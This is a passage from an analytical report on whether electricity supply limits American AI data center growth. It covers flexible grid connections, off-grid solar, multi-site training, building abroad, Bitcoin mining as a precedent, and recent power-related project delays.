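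Brian Janous, cofounder of the site developer Cloverleaf Infrastructure, told Canary Media that when a utility says it can't supply a project, it means it can't do so during certain hours of the day. Flexible demand means using less grid power during those hours. A data center can pause some of its work, move it to another site, slow its chips by lowering their voltage, or switch to batteries and generators. Training is easier to pause than a service that customers are using.

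### The Duke University estimate

Norris and colleagues estimated how much new demand the grid could carry if the new customers cut back whenever total demand would otherwise exceed its past record. They used nine years of hourly data, from 2016 to 2024, for 22 balancing authorities, the organisations that match supply and demand in each area. Together these serve 95% of the country's peak load. For each area, they took the highest demand recorded in summer and in winter as the limit, added a constant new load to every hour, and counted any excess as energy the new customers would have to give up:

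share of energy given up = sum over all hours of max(0, D + L − P) ÷ (L × hours in the year)

D is existing demand in a given hour, L is the new load and P is the record demand for the season. Suppose the record is 100 GW and the new load is 10 GW. When existing demand is below 90 GW, the new customers run at full power. At 93 GW, they have to cut 3 GW, or 30% of their load. Norris and colleagues raised L until the share of their load that new customers had to cut, averaged over the nine years, reached a chosen level.

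| Share of yearly energy given up | Room for new load | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

PJM, the grid with the clearest shortage of generation, has room for about 13 GW of new load at 0.25% curtailment and 24 GW at 1%. PJM expects data centers to add 30 GW to its peak demand by 2030.

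A site loses much less computing by giving up 1% of the year's energy than by waiting. If it opens six months late, it loses half a year of computing, as much as it would lose in 50 years of 1% cuts. A site with batteries might lose no computing to the cuts, since most large batteries last longer than the average cut.

The cuts are uneven, however. At the 0.25% level, the new customers have to drop more than half their load in about 12 of the 85 hours, and all of it if existing demand equals its past record. A data center that can slow its chips by only a quarter would therefore need generators or batteries for the worst hours.

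The first companies to accept flexible connections also get the best terms. Increasing the load by 50 GW, from 76 GW to 126 GW, raises the average cut over the year from 0.19 GW to 1.26 GW. If utilities imposed all the additional cuts on the companies that connected later, those companies would lose about 2.1% of their energy.

### Why the usable amount may be smaller

Norris and colleagues call their result a first-order estimate and warn that it doesn't accurately measure how much load the system can accept. Its main omission is the limited capacity of the network. A region may have plenty of idle power plants while the line to a particular site is already full. The utility then has to upgrade the line or find generation nearby, so the site again faces a long wait.

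The calculation also leaves out how power plants operate. Some take hours to start, and owners shut many down for maintenance in spring and autumn, but Norris and colleagues still use the summer record as the limit in those seasons. On a grid with a lot of wind and solar power, the risk of a shortage may be highest on a windless evening with only moderate demand. Plants also close permanently, as many have in PJM's territory, so a grid may no longer be able to meet the record demand of past years.

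Other simplifications make the estimate too low. The calculation leaves out the reserves that grid operators keep beyond the highest demand they have seen. Real data centers also don't draw their maximum power in every hour. It is hard to say which errors are larger. Epoch AI relies on the Duke figures in its own optimistic forecast, but worries that nobody knows what would happen if operators tried this with close to 100 GW.

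Even if all 76 GW were usable, the growth of American AI after the end of 2026 would use them up by about the autumn of 2028, assuming AI capacity was about 15 GW at the end of 2025 and doubled every year. New factories and electric vehicles would need some of the 76 GW too. Flexible demand could therefore give a research cascade up to two years of growth while utilities build plants and lines.

### Trials and contracts

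Data centers have rarely taken part in programmes that pay electricity users to cut their demand. Operators promise their customers uninterrupted service, many buildings house several tenants who would have to agree, and the payments are small. A faster grid connection is worth far more to operators than those payments.

Google has the most advanced publicly known program for flexible data center demand. It first developed a way to delay tasks such as processing YouTube videos when grids in Belgium and Taiwan were strained. According to Google's *How we’re making data centers more flexible to benefit power grids*, it then cut the power used for machine learning during three grid events in a trial with the utility in Omaha, Nebraska. It later signed agreements with utilities in Indiana and Tennessee. In *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth*, Terrell (2026), Google's head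 of advanced energy, reports that by March 2026 Google had contracts with five utilities that together let it cut or shift 1 GW of demand. Terrell says the contracts help new data centers connect more quickly.

One gigawatt of promised cuts is a serious commitment, but Terrell doesn't say how much a single site can cut or how often utilities can ask it to. Google also warns that it can offer flexibility only at certain locations, because Search, Maps and cloud customers such as hospitals need reliable service. A site used only for AI research would have fewer such obligations.

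Regulators and utilities are still working out the terms. Wilden (2026) reports in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* that in July 2026 the state approved an AI data center beside a wind farm on condition that it cut its demand rapidly in grid emergencies. Wilden thinks the order could become an early template. The consultants Muthiah and Parmar (2026) write in *How load flexibility buys time for America’s data center boom* that developers in markets short of supply increasingly have to bring either their own power or flexible demand.

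But Trabish (2026) found in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* that the two sides still lacked common operating guidelines. EPRI runs a three-year trial programme called DCFlex to develop them. The programme had grown from 14 to 45 members by the time Energy Central published *Unlocking AI Potential with Data Center Flexibility*.

Compulsory flexibility has met more resistance. In 2025, PJM proposed letting data centers avoid some charges by agreeing to lose power first in an emergency, and forcing them to take part if too few volunteered. Data centers objected to getting worse service than existing customers, and FERC rejected most of a later PJM plan in October 2026. A utility can't count on flexible demand until a contract or rule requires the customer to switch off, so these disputes lengthen the time to power even where the machines are ready.

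### Off-grid solar

A solar microgrid needs no grid connection. Panels run the data center and charge batteries during the day, the batteries supply it at night, and gas generators cover long cloudy periods. Kyle Baranko and four coauthors from Stripe, Paces and Scale Microgrids modeled thousands of such systems. In their summary for North American Clean Energy, *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*, they estimate that the US Southwest could support more than 1,200 GW of data centers this way, far more than AI is expected to need by 2030.

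In one model of off-grid power, a system that gets 90% of its energy from solar costs $23 per megawatt-hour more than one that runs on gas alone, while a 44% solar system costs about the same as gas. For a gigawatt site, the $23 premium comes to about $200 million a year. If the site brought in $10 billion a year in revenue, opening about a week earlier would cover one year of that premium.

The full report, in a passage that Epoch AI quotes, estimates around two years to operation. It allows one to two years to acquire the site and get permits and another one to two years to build, or two to four years in total if the stages run in sequence. In their later summary, Baranko and colleagues say that 12 to 18 months is possible with streamlined approvals and parallel development. Two years is therefore a reasonable target for a capable builder who already has land, but too short as a general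 estimate.

Land needs are large but manageable. Epoch AI's figure is about 30 square kilometers for each gigawatt of panels. Even in a desert, panels average only about a quarter of their rated power over the year, so a 1 GW data center that gets 90% of its energy from the sun needs at least 3.6 GW of panels, and perhaps 5 GW to allow for battery losses and short winter days. That is 110 to 150 square kilometers, around twice the area of Manhattan. Supplying 1,200 GW this way would take about a tenth of all the sunny land that Epoch AI counts in the United States.

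Construction is a tighter limit than land. The United States installed about 40 GW of solar panels in 2024, so ten such sites would need as many panels as the country installs in a year. Panels are plentiful, since American factories could make 55 GW a year by mid-2025, and developers don't have to wait years for them as they do for large gas turbines. However, a 90% solar site may still need enough gas generators to run at nearly full power through a week of bad weather. It saves most of the fuel but may not need many fewer generators, unless the laboratory is willing to slow its work in such weeks.

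Avoiding gas completely is much harder. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025) identifies seasonal variation in sunlight as a central problem, because batteries that last a night can't store summer solar energy for winter. It proposes storing hydrogen in underground salt caverns, which would add another large project to the schedule.

No one appears to have built a gigawatt data center that runs mainly on off-grid solar, and Epoch AI knew of no plans for one in December 2025. The systems under way are much smaller. The data center company Crusoe has worked with the battery recycler Redwood Materials on a system for smaller data centers, according to Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence*. The battery company FFD Power is installing a system in the Nevada desert for a cryptocurrency-mining firm, according to pv magazine's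 *Off-grid and on-site* (2026).

Developers of larger off-grid projects have chosen gas. The developer of GW Ranch in Texas plans 5 GW of gas power with 1.8 GW of batteries and aims to open the first gigawatt in 2028, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Pacifico, Zenith Volts and Fermi America propose gigawatt-scale energy solutions with BESS*.

Baranko and colleagues blame habit, the difficulty of financing the first project of its kind, and outdated views of cost. Lenders have some reason for caution. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) describes a small off-grid site in Virginia that lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in July and had to run on diesel. A solar site would have more kinds of equipment to coordinate and no grid to fall back on.

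### Training one model across many sites

Flexible connections and solar plants can supply a lot of power in total, but a large training run normally needs it in one place. EPRI and Epoch AI forecast that the largest run of 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW, while even the highest-capacity American transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. Utilities also take longer to approve big customers. Requests for more than 200 MW take over 55 months, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* The paper also describes how a developer could divide a 10 GW run among smaller sites.

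Epoch AI's example uses 23 sites beside gas plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometer ring of optical fiber connects them. Every site holds a complete copy of the model. For each training step, the developer divides a batch of text among the sites, and each site calculates how the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) should change to fit its share better. The sites then exchange and combine these results, called gradients, so that every copy of the model changes in the same way.

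The exchange has to be fast because it happens every five seconds or so. Epoch AI assumes a huge model with 72 trillion parameters and 16 bits for each gradient, which is about 1.15 petabits, or 1.15 million billion bits. Each link carries 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, and light takes 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber:

time per exchange = 1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second + 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km ≈ 0.19 + 0.02 = 0.21 seconds

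That is less than 5% of the five seconds spent calculating, so a run that would take 100 days at a single site would take at most 105. It could take less time, because a site can start sending some gradients while it is still calculating others. The fiber and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

Developers have already split training across sites on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Much of the work in a research cascade would be easier to spread out than Epoch AI's example, because separate experiments, copies of AI researchers and the generation of training data don't have to exchange gradients every few seconds.

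The design is less convincing as a source of power. The largest of the 23 plants, in Maryland, produces only 2% of what it could in a year because it exists to meet peak demand. If a data center used that plant's output all year, the region would lose that power when it was needed most, so the sites would have to cut their demand at the peak. A developer could shift part of each batch from a site in a heat wave to the others, but all 23 sites are in the eastern half of the country, and a large heat wave could affect most of them at once.

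Epoch AI concedes that these plants probably won't be available, and expects companies to prefer single large campuses while they can find them. Many sites mean more permits, more local opposition and more links that can fail. But the example shows that a laboratory with ten 1 GW sites doesn't need a 10 GW site to train its largest model.

Spreading a run over volunteers' computers on the ordinary internet is much less practical. Home connections upload at around 60 megabits a second, so one exchange of the gradients in the 10 GW example would take about seven months. Compression and different training methods can greatly reduce that time, and such projects have grown about 20-fold a year. Still, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* considers them unlikely to gather as much computing power as the leading laboratories this decade.

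### Building in other countries

An American power shortage limits the world's AI research only if developers can't build elsewhere and nobody else can take the lead. China is the obvious test case because it has plenty of electricity. Its electricity demand grows each year by more than Germany's total consumption, according to *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025). Germany uses roughly 500 terawatt-hours a year, about as much as the IEA expects the world's data centers to add between 2025 and 2030.

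David Fishman, an expert on Chinese electricity, told Roytburg that China's reserve margin, its capacity beyond peak demand, has never fallen below 80% to 100%. American regional grids typically have about 15%. If Fishman's figure counts wind and solar plants at their full rated output, it overstates what China could supply on a still winter evening. But China has idle coal plants, which can run at any hour, and Fishman says the country could use them if AI demand outgrew its new renewable plants.

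China is short of chips rather than power. Epoch AI judged in December 2025 that serious deficits in the number and quality of China's chips would hold the country back even with unlimited power. Cheap electricity can partly make up for lower quality, since a chip that does half as much computation per joule is still useful to an owner with twice the power, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips. The best chips and the most abundant power are therefore in different countries, and a power limit in the United States would ease if more chips could go to places with spare electricity.

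The Gulf states have gas, sunlight and money, and they already supply electricity to single customers on the scale of the largest data centers. Bahrain's aluminium smelter draws 1.6 GW, and Saudi Arabia's Maaden smelter draws 1.2 GW. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced plans for a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi.

Building in the Gulf has its own risks. In April 2026, during the war in Iran, Epoch AI concluded that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the growth of AI computing, but could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. A laboratory in the middle of a research cascade might also hesitate to keep its most valuable models abroad, and the American government could block the export of the chips. The laboratory could more easily serve its customers from the Gulf and use its American sites for research.

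Some companies want to put data centers in orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant. Epoch AI forecasts that the United States will have enough power for AI until 2030. That forecast relies on gas, solar, flexible demand and some geothermal energy, not on orbital data centers.

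## Bitcoin mining as a precedent for rapid growth in power use

Bitcoin miners built a worldwide load of roughly 20 GW in about fifteen years, and in 2021 they moved much of it out of China within months. They are the closest precedent for AI developers, because they also fill buildings with specialised chips and look for electricity wherever they can get it quickly.

### How mining turns electricity into revenue

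Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. Miners bundle transactions into blocks and compete to add the next block to a shared record. The winner is the first to find a number that, when combined with the block's data and run through a fixed formula, gives a result beginning with enough zeros. Machines can find this number only by guessing, and each guess is called a hash. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) explains that the winner receives 3.125 new bitcoins plus transaction fees, and that the network adjusts the difficulty so that someone wins about every ten minutes.

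Together, miners therefore earn about 450 new bitcoins a day, however many machines they run. A new machine increases its owner's share and reduces everyone else's. Miners keep adding machines as long as doing so is profitable, so the value of the coins limits how much electricity they can afford. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* found that electricity makes up over 80% of miners' cash operating costs, at a median price of $45 per megawatt-hour. The Block's *2026 Bitcoin Mining Outlook* (2025) put miners' 2025 revenue at about $17.2 billion. At $45 per megawatt-hour, that would buy 382 terawatt-hours, an average of 44 GW over the year. Miners used about half as much, since they also had to pay for machines and buildings.

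In the short run, each owner decides whether to leave a machine on. It pays to do so as long as

energy per hash × price of electricity ≤ revenue per hash

Bitcoin mining revenue fell to a record low of $19.04 a day for each quadrillion hashes per second on December 6, 2026, according to *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026). At that revenue, a machine paying 5 cents per kilowatt-hour had to use less than about 15.9 joules per trillion hashes to cover its electricity. Bitmain's S21 XP uses 13.5 joules per trillion hashes and earned about 77 cents a day after electricity. The older S19K Pro uses 23 and lost about a dollar a day.

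When bitcoin's price rises, miners switch old machines back on and order new ones. The Congressional Research Service cites an Energy Department model in which each $1,000 rise in the monthly price was associated with an additional 0.58 terawatt-hours of electricity use by American miners. The number of new coins per block halves roughly every four years, which slows growth in mining's demand for electricity. AI has no equivalent rule, and the total revenue from running AI systems can grow if they become more useful.

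### Growth in gigawatts

Nobody meters the whole network, so the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates its power use. Anyone can work out the total number of hashes per second (the hashrate) from the public record, but not how much energy the machines use per hash. The Centre's *Methodology* applies the rule above to more than 100 models of mining machine, assuming electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. It averages the profitable models, weighting recent ones more heavily, and adds 10% for cooling and other overhead. The lower bound assumes that every miner uses the most efficient machine on the market, and the upper bound assumes that every miner uses the least efficient one that is still profitable.

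| Period | Cambridge's central estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | 6.1 GW | index |
| 2021 | 10.2 GW | index, revised |
| 2022 | 10.9 GW | index, revised |
| 2023 | 13.7 GW | index |
| January 2024 | 19.0 GW | index |
| June 2024 | 15.8 GW | survey of miners |
| November 2024 | 20.8 GW | index |
| December 2025 | 21.7 GW | survey of miners, preliminary |

The Cambridge index gives a wide range for Bitcoin's power use: 2.4 to 16.7 GW when the index began in 2019, and 9.1 to 44.0 GW in January 2024, according to CoinGeek's *Cambridge index tracks Bitcoin energy consumption in real time*. Neumueller (2023), in *Bitcoin electricity consumption*, lowered the estimate for 2021 by 14% after finding that the index had assumed too many old machines. The apparent dip in June 2024 comes from the change of method.

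Both methods give similar growth rates. The index rose by about 4.5 GW a year, from 14 GW in May 2023 to 20.8 GW in November 2024 (TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly*, 2024). The survey estimates rose by about 4 GW a year between June 2024 and December 2025.

### China's ban in 2021

Chinese miners supplied three quarters of the world's hashrate in September 2019 and regularly moved between regions. Cambridge's *New data reveals timeline of China’s Bitcoin mining exodus* shows that Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1% during the 2020 rainy season, when its dams had surplus power. The share of Xinjiang, which relies mainly on coal, fell from 55.1% to 9.6%.

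By May 2021, China's share of the world total had fallen to 44%. The government banned mining in June, and the mining that operators declared in mainland China dropped to almost nothing. Worldwide hashrate fell from about 181 exahashes (billion billion hashes) per second in May to 85 on July 3, according to Forkast's *Bitcoin hashrate recovers China crypto ban*. It returned to about its May level roughly six months after the ban.

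*The Great Mining Migration* (2021) describes the recovery in Bitcoin mining as the result of containers of machines reaching their destinations. By August 2021, the United States had 42.7 exahashes per second of mining capacity, Kazakhstan had 21.9 and Canada had 11.5. In January 2022, the United States had 37.8% of global capacity, up from 3.4% two years earlier, and Kazakhstan had 13.2%.

However, not all the lost computing left China. Cambridge's *Bitcoin mining new data reveal a surprising resurgence* found that covert mining had brought the country back to 21.1% of worldwide hashrate, or about 40 of roughly 190 exahashes per second. That was more than half of what China had before the ban. Hashrate outside China had risen by about 60 exahashes per second in eight months. At Neumueller's estimate of average efficiency for 2021, the machines behind this increase would draw about 3.8 GW.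 Many were probably newer and more efficient, so 2 to 4 GW is a reasonable range.

Shortages of power and space delayed even miners who had chips and money, but for months rather than years. Neumueller cites evidence that even new machines sat in warehouses after the ban because data centers had no room for them.

### Where miners found power

Miners looked for electricity that nobody else wanted at the time. In *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations*, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2024) reports that some miners settled near large hydroelectric dams and others beside power plants that had been running well below capacity. At five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania, generation rose sharply after miners arrived in 2021. One Pennsylvania operation took its power directly from a nuclear plant next door.

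Miners also found power at oil fields, where drillers often burn off, or flare, natural gas that no pipeline can collect. A miner can put a container of machines beside the well, with a gas-fired generator to power them. Old factory sites were another option because they have large grid connections. Two mining companies took over the site of a former aluminium smelter in Rockdale, Texas, where each expected to need up to 500 megawatts.

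In Texas, miners also gained access to the grid by agreeing to switch off when supply was short. ERCOT set up a program for large flexible loads in 2022 and had enrolled up to 1,530 megawatts by early 2024. Miners lose little by switching off during a price spike, and they can resell electricity they bought in advance or receive payments for cutting demand. Critics object to paying miners during heat waves and storms, when other customers' costs rise.

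Even so, miners met limits like those AI developers now face. Several towns in New York stopped approving new mines, and the state imposed a two-year moratorium in 2022. In Texas, miners had requested 41 GW by 2023, about twice what miners worldwide used, but ERCOT had approved planning studies for only 9 GW.

### Mining's share of American electricity

The EIA estimated that mining used 0.6% to 2.3% of American electricity in 2023, or 25 to 91 terawatt-hours. It took Cambridge's range for worldwide use and assumed that 38% of mining was in the United States. Applying the same share to Cambridge's central estimate gives about 45 terawatt-hours, an average of 5.2 GW.

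The EIA also identified 137 mining sites and found the maximum demand of 101 of them, which totaled 10,275 MW. That is again 2.3% of average national demand, which is about 450,000 MW, but it compares the sites' maximum demand with a national average. If the sites run at 80% of their maximum, as the EIA assumes, they use about 1.8% of average national demand.

The EIA tried to measure mining's electricity use with a compulsory survey, but withdrew it in March 2024 after mining companies sued. EPRI cites an Energy Department estimate that mining used about 50 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.2% of U.S. electricity use.

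### Mining and AI compared

| | Bitcoin mining | AI data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide load, end of 2025 | about 22 GW | about 30 GW |
| Speed of growth | about 4 GW a year | roughly doubling each year |
| Interruptions | can stop at any moment | training and research can pause, but many users expect constant service |
| Data links | an ordinary internet connection | fast links between chips, and fiber to the site |
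| Revenue per megawatt-hour | $35–125 | about $1,140–1,370 |

The loads are similar in size, although the AI figure is what the chips would draw at full power and the mining figure is an estimate of actual use. AI's load is growing much faster. If AI's demand doubles again in 2026, it will add 30 GW in a year, about seven times what miners added in their fastest years.

Miners can use scattered and unreliable power because each guess is independent of the others. A machine that switches off loses no work in progress, and machines at different sites need to exchange almost no data. The 101 sites in the EIA's count averaged about 100 megawatts each, so a gigawatt of mining could be spread over about ten of them. A large AI training run can't be spread out as freely because its chips have to exchange results every few seconds.

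The revenue figures for mining come from two calculations. The first divides the $17.2 billion that miners earned in 2025 by survey estimates of their annual electricity use, 138 terawatt-hours in mid-2024 and 190 in late 2025, which gives $91 to $125 per megawatt-hour. The second uses the record low of December 2026, when the S21 XP mining machine earned about $59 per megawatt-hour and the S19K Pro about $35. The AI figure comes from SemiAnalysis's 2025 estimate of revenue per gigawatt.

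AI data centers cost much more to build than mining sites, but they still earn more per megawatt-hour after subtracting that cost. Chips and buildings cost $6 billion to $9 billion a year per gigawatt, or roughly $680 to $1,030 per megawatt-hour. That leaves about $110 to $690 for electricity, other running costs and profit, while the S21 XP earned only $59 in total. An AI developer can therefore outbid a miner for the same power and will keep running at electricity prices that make every miner switch off.

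The precedent has mixed implications for the third premise, that power cannot arrive in time. Miners found a few gigawatts outside China in eight months, and the American share of the network grew from around 0.2 GW to 4 GW in two years. A single laboratory that needs one or two gigawatts for a research cascade should be able to do as well, especially since it can afford sources that were too expensive for miners. But miners mostly relied on idle plants and spare connections, which run out, so their experience gives no reason to think that anyone can find tens of gigawatts of steady power every year.

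### Turning mines into AI data centers

AI developers can also take over miners' power supplies. In March 2024, the mining company Core Scientific agreed to turn a facility in Austin, Texas, into an AI data center for CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing. Ben Gagnon of the Canadian miner Bitfarms had already concluded in late 2023 that its most valuable asset was its power supply. The deal led him to see AI companies as the right customers for that power, according to Tully (2026), in *Meet “Captain Keel,” the 37-year-old steering a Bitcoin miner*. Bitfarms became Keel Infrastructure in April 2026, and in July it won local approval for a 96-megawatt AI data center in Sherbrooke, Quebec.

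Other miners have followed. Core Scientific now gets 92% of its revenue from housing other companies' computers and will stop mining by the end of 2026, according to Chowdhary's *Core Scientific Exits Bitcoin Mining by End of 2026* (2026). In June the developer AiOnX paid $500 million for a major stake in Genesis Digital Assets, whose mines it plans to convert, as Amir reports in *A top data center provider is spending $500 million* (2026). CleanSpark signed a $6.6 billion AI lease in November, according to PRISM MarketView's *CleanSpark and Core Scientific Bet Big on AI* (2026).

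Despite these announcements, only about 10% of the miners in Cambridge's latest survey had allocated any power to AI, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*. A mine is often a basic building without enough fiber, water or cooling for AI servers, and Gagnon's plan was to demolish the mines and build new data centers on the sites. Converting a mine therefore avoids the wait for a grid connection but not the time needed to build a data center.

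Falling mining revenue may free more sites for AI. *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) reports that hashrate fell about 12% between late 2025 and July 2026. If power use fell in proportion, miners gave up about 2.6 GW, partly to supply AI and partly because their machines were losing money. But even all 10.3 GW that the EIA counted at American mines would cover less than three months of growth in AI's demand, if that demand reaches 60 GW at the end of 2026 and keeps doubling each year.

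Converting a Bitcoin mine to an AI data center can also make a regional power shortage worse. A Texas miner that switches off on the hottest afternoons adds nothing to peak demand, but an AI data center that takes over its grid connection will add to the peak unless the new owner accepts the same interruptions.

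## Whether power has slowed AI development so far

Difficulty getting power has delayed some of the largest AI data centers since late 2025, in one case probably by two years, but the industry as a whole has kept growing fast. The third premise, that power cannot arrive in time, is therefore true of particular sites. It is harder to tell how much difference this has made overall.

### Chips without powered buildings

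The best-known evidence of delay comes from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. In late 2025 he said on a podcast with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that Microsoft's biggest problem was power and finishing buildings near it fast enough. "It's not a supply issue of chips," Nadella said, according to Redmond Magazine's *Generation AI* (2025). Microsoft had chips that it couldn't plug in because it lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings ready to take servers.

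Nadella's admission is credible because it was embarrassing, but he did not say how many chips were idle or for how long. A warm shell also needs walls and cooling, not only electricity, so slow construction could have caused part of the shortage.

If idle chips had been common everywhere, AI would have used much less electricity than chip sales implied. In 2025 it used an estimated 11 GW or so, compared with the 13 GW implied by sales. A huge stock of idle chips is therefore unlikely, although the estimates are too rough to rule out a gigawatt or two of them.

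### The Stargate sites

Stargate is a $500 billion project by OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank to build more than 9 GW of data centers at seven American sites by 2029. In April 2026 only the site in Abilene, Texas, was running, at 0.3 GW of a planned 1.2 GW, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Epoch had estimated 0.6 GW until a post by Oracle implied the lower number.

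Abilene has since nearly caught up. In 2025 Epoch AI expected it to pass 1 GW in July 2026. By November it had 0.82 GW of computing equipment. If cooling and other overhead add 30% to 40%, its total was between 1.07 and 1.15 GW, so it probably passed 1 GW no more than about four months late. In the same forecast, Epoch expected four other sites to reach 1 GW between January and May. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 were well above 1 GW by November, but Microsoft's site in Fayetteville and Meta's Prometheus had less computing equipment than Abilene and may still have been below 1 GW.

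The site in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, which accounts for about a quarter of Stargate's planned capacity, is in much worse trouble, and the cause there is clearly power. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) reports that the developers planned two on-site gas plants and applied for permits that would keep each just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter federal review. State regulators calculated that one plant could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388. They also received about 7,155 public comments and postponed their decision from April to July.

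Oracle withdrew the applications in April and switched to fuel cells, which would emit only about 37 tons. But the fuel cells also needed gas, and the site had no pipeline. New Mexico's land office had already refused to let one cross state land, and in May FERC ordered a full review of the route. The pipeline was supposed to open in August 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate of when the site would first have power from 2027 to 2029.

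Oracle, the site's tenant, disputes this. In September it sent the developer a notice of force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a party from its obligations because of events outside its control. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* that the notice would let Oracle postpone payments if the site missed its 2028 target, but that the company said the project remained on schedule. Oracle would have had little reason to send the notice if it expected no delay.

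Permits may also hold up gas-powered sites in Texas. Chevron's decision on whether to build one for Microsoft could slip to 2027 after the state froze permits, according to *Texas politics may delay Chevron data centre decision* (Stan, 2026).

### Late buildings with other causes

Other late projects had enough power, or at least had more pressing problems. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe two of them.

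| Site | Delay | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate, Abilene | up to about four months in reaching 1 GW | unclear |
| Stargate, New Mexico | first power moved from 2027 to 2029 (Oracle disagrees) | air permits, gas pipeline |
| Nebius, New Jersey, first 50 MW | ten or eleven months instead of four | late deliveries, slow installation of cooling and other equipment |
| Core Scientific, Denton, Texas | past the end of 2025 | permits, redesign for newer chips, weather |

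Missed dates partly reflect how optimistic the schedule was. Construction of the New Jersey building was still very fast by industry standards, and it was late only because the developer, which had never built a data center in the United States, had promised a schedule that was close to impossible.

Labour shortages are another common cause of delays. Satellite images suggested possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays*, and construction executives complained of too few electricians and pipe fitters. Oracle and SB Energy, the SoftBank company building a Stargate site in Texas, denied that their projects were late. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, names shortages of skilled labour and equipment, and local opposition, as threats to even high-profile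 projects.

### Forecasts of missed deadlines

Arshad reports that Kathryn Burke of Marsh expects 50% to 60% of data center projects to be late. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecasts that about 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year will open on time, and about 50% of the capacity scheduled for the next two years.

Goldman found that historically only 72% of data centers due within four quarters had opened on time. Its forecast for the next year therefore raises the late share from 28% to about 40%, a moderate increase. If all of that 40% opened a full year late, the average delay across all scheduled capacity would be about five months. Goldman names supply chain and labour shortages as the most common causes of delay.

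In July 2026, the energy data firm Currence estimated that 30% to 50% of the large-scale data center capacity due that year would be delayed, since 11 of 16 GW showed no visible construction (Patrizio, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, 2026). But another firm, Sightline Climate, had already reported in February that 11 GW showed no signs of construction (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026). Work on some of that capacity would probably have started by July, so Currence's estimate may rest on old data.

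Knuhtsen and colleagues, who work for SemiAnalysis, dispute Sightline's count of about 5 GW under construction for 2026 in the United States. Satellite images showed that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than that. Much of the supposedly delayed capacity consisted of announcements by developers with no customer, no permits and no equipment on order. In six months, SemiAnalysis's own forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% for buildings that the big cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for buildings they rent. SemiAnalysis sells this forecast and profits from discrediting rival ones, but checking sites one by one is a better method than adding up press releases.

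### Why continued growth proves little

Those who doubt that power has slowed AI development can point to continued growth in data centers and model capabilities. Epoch AI found that the size of the largest data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Goldman expected the United States to add 13.6 GW of data center capacity in 2026, up from 8.5 GW in 2025 and 6.4 GW in 2024. Leading models gained 16 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index between February 2025 and the spring of 2026.

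But growth can stay fast while every project is late. Suppose capacity would double every ten months if power were always ready, and that waiting for power makes each site d months late. Then

actual capacity = capacity without delays ÷ 2^(d/10)

Capacity still doubles every ten months, whatever the value of d. A graph of the growth rate would therefore look the same with a four-month delay as with a two-year delay, although the first leaves the industry with 24% less capacity than it would otherwise have and the second leaves it with 81% less. The growth rate falls only if the delay keeps getting longer. If the delay lengthened by two months every year, capacity would double every twelve months.

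The improvement in models is even weaker evidence that power hasn't limited AI development. Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, so models would have kept improving for some time even without any new power capacity.

### Chips, memory and money

Power must also be scarcer than every other input to set the pace of AI development, and in 2026 several others were scarce. C. C. Wei, the chairman of TSMC, told investors that the bottleneck for AI infrastructure was the supply of wafers (the silicon discs on which TSMC makes chips), not power. Wei sees the orders of nearly every AI chip designer. Those designers would have had less reason to press TSMC for more chips if their customers had been unable to power the ones they already had.

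High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, was also scarce. Limits on this memory and on chip packaging, which joins it to the processor, affected companies' access to GPUs and the price of cloud computing, according to eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026). Howell's *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (2026) describes how AI's demand for this memory was creating shortages in other industries by September.

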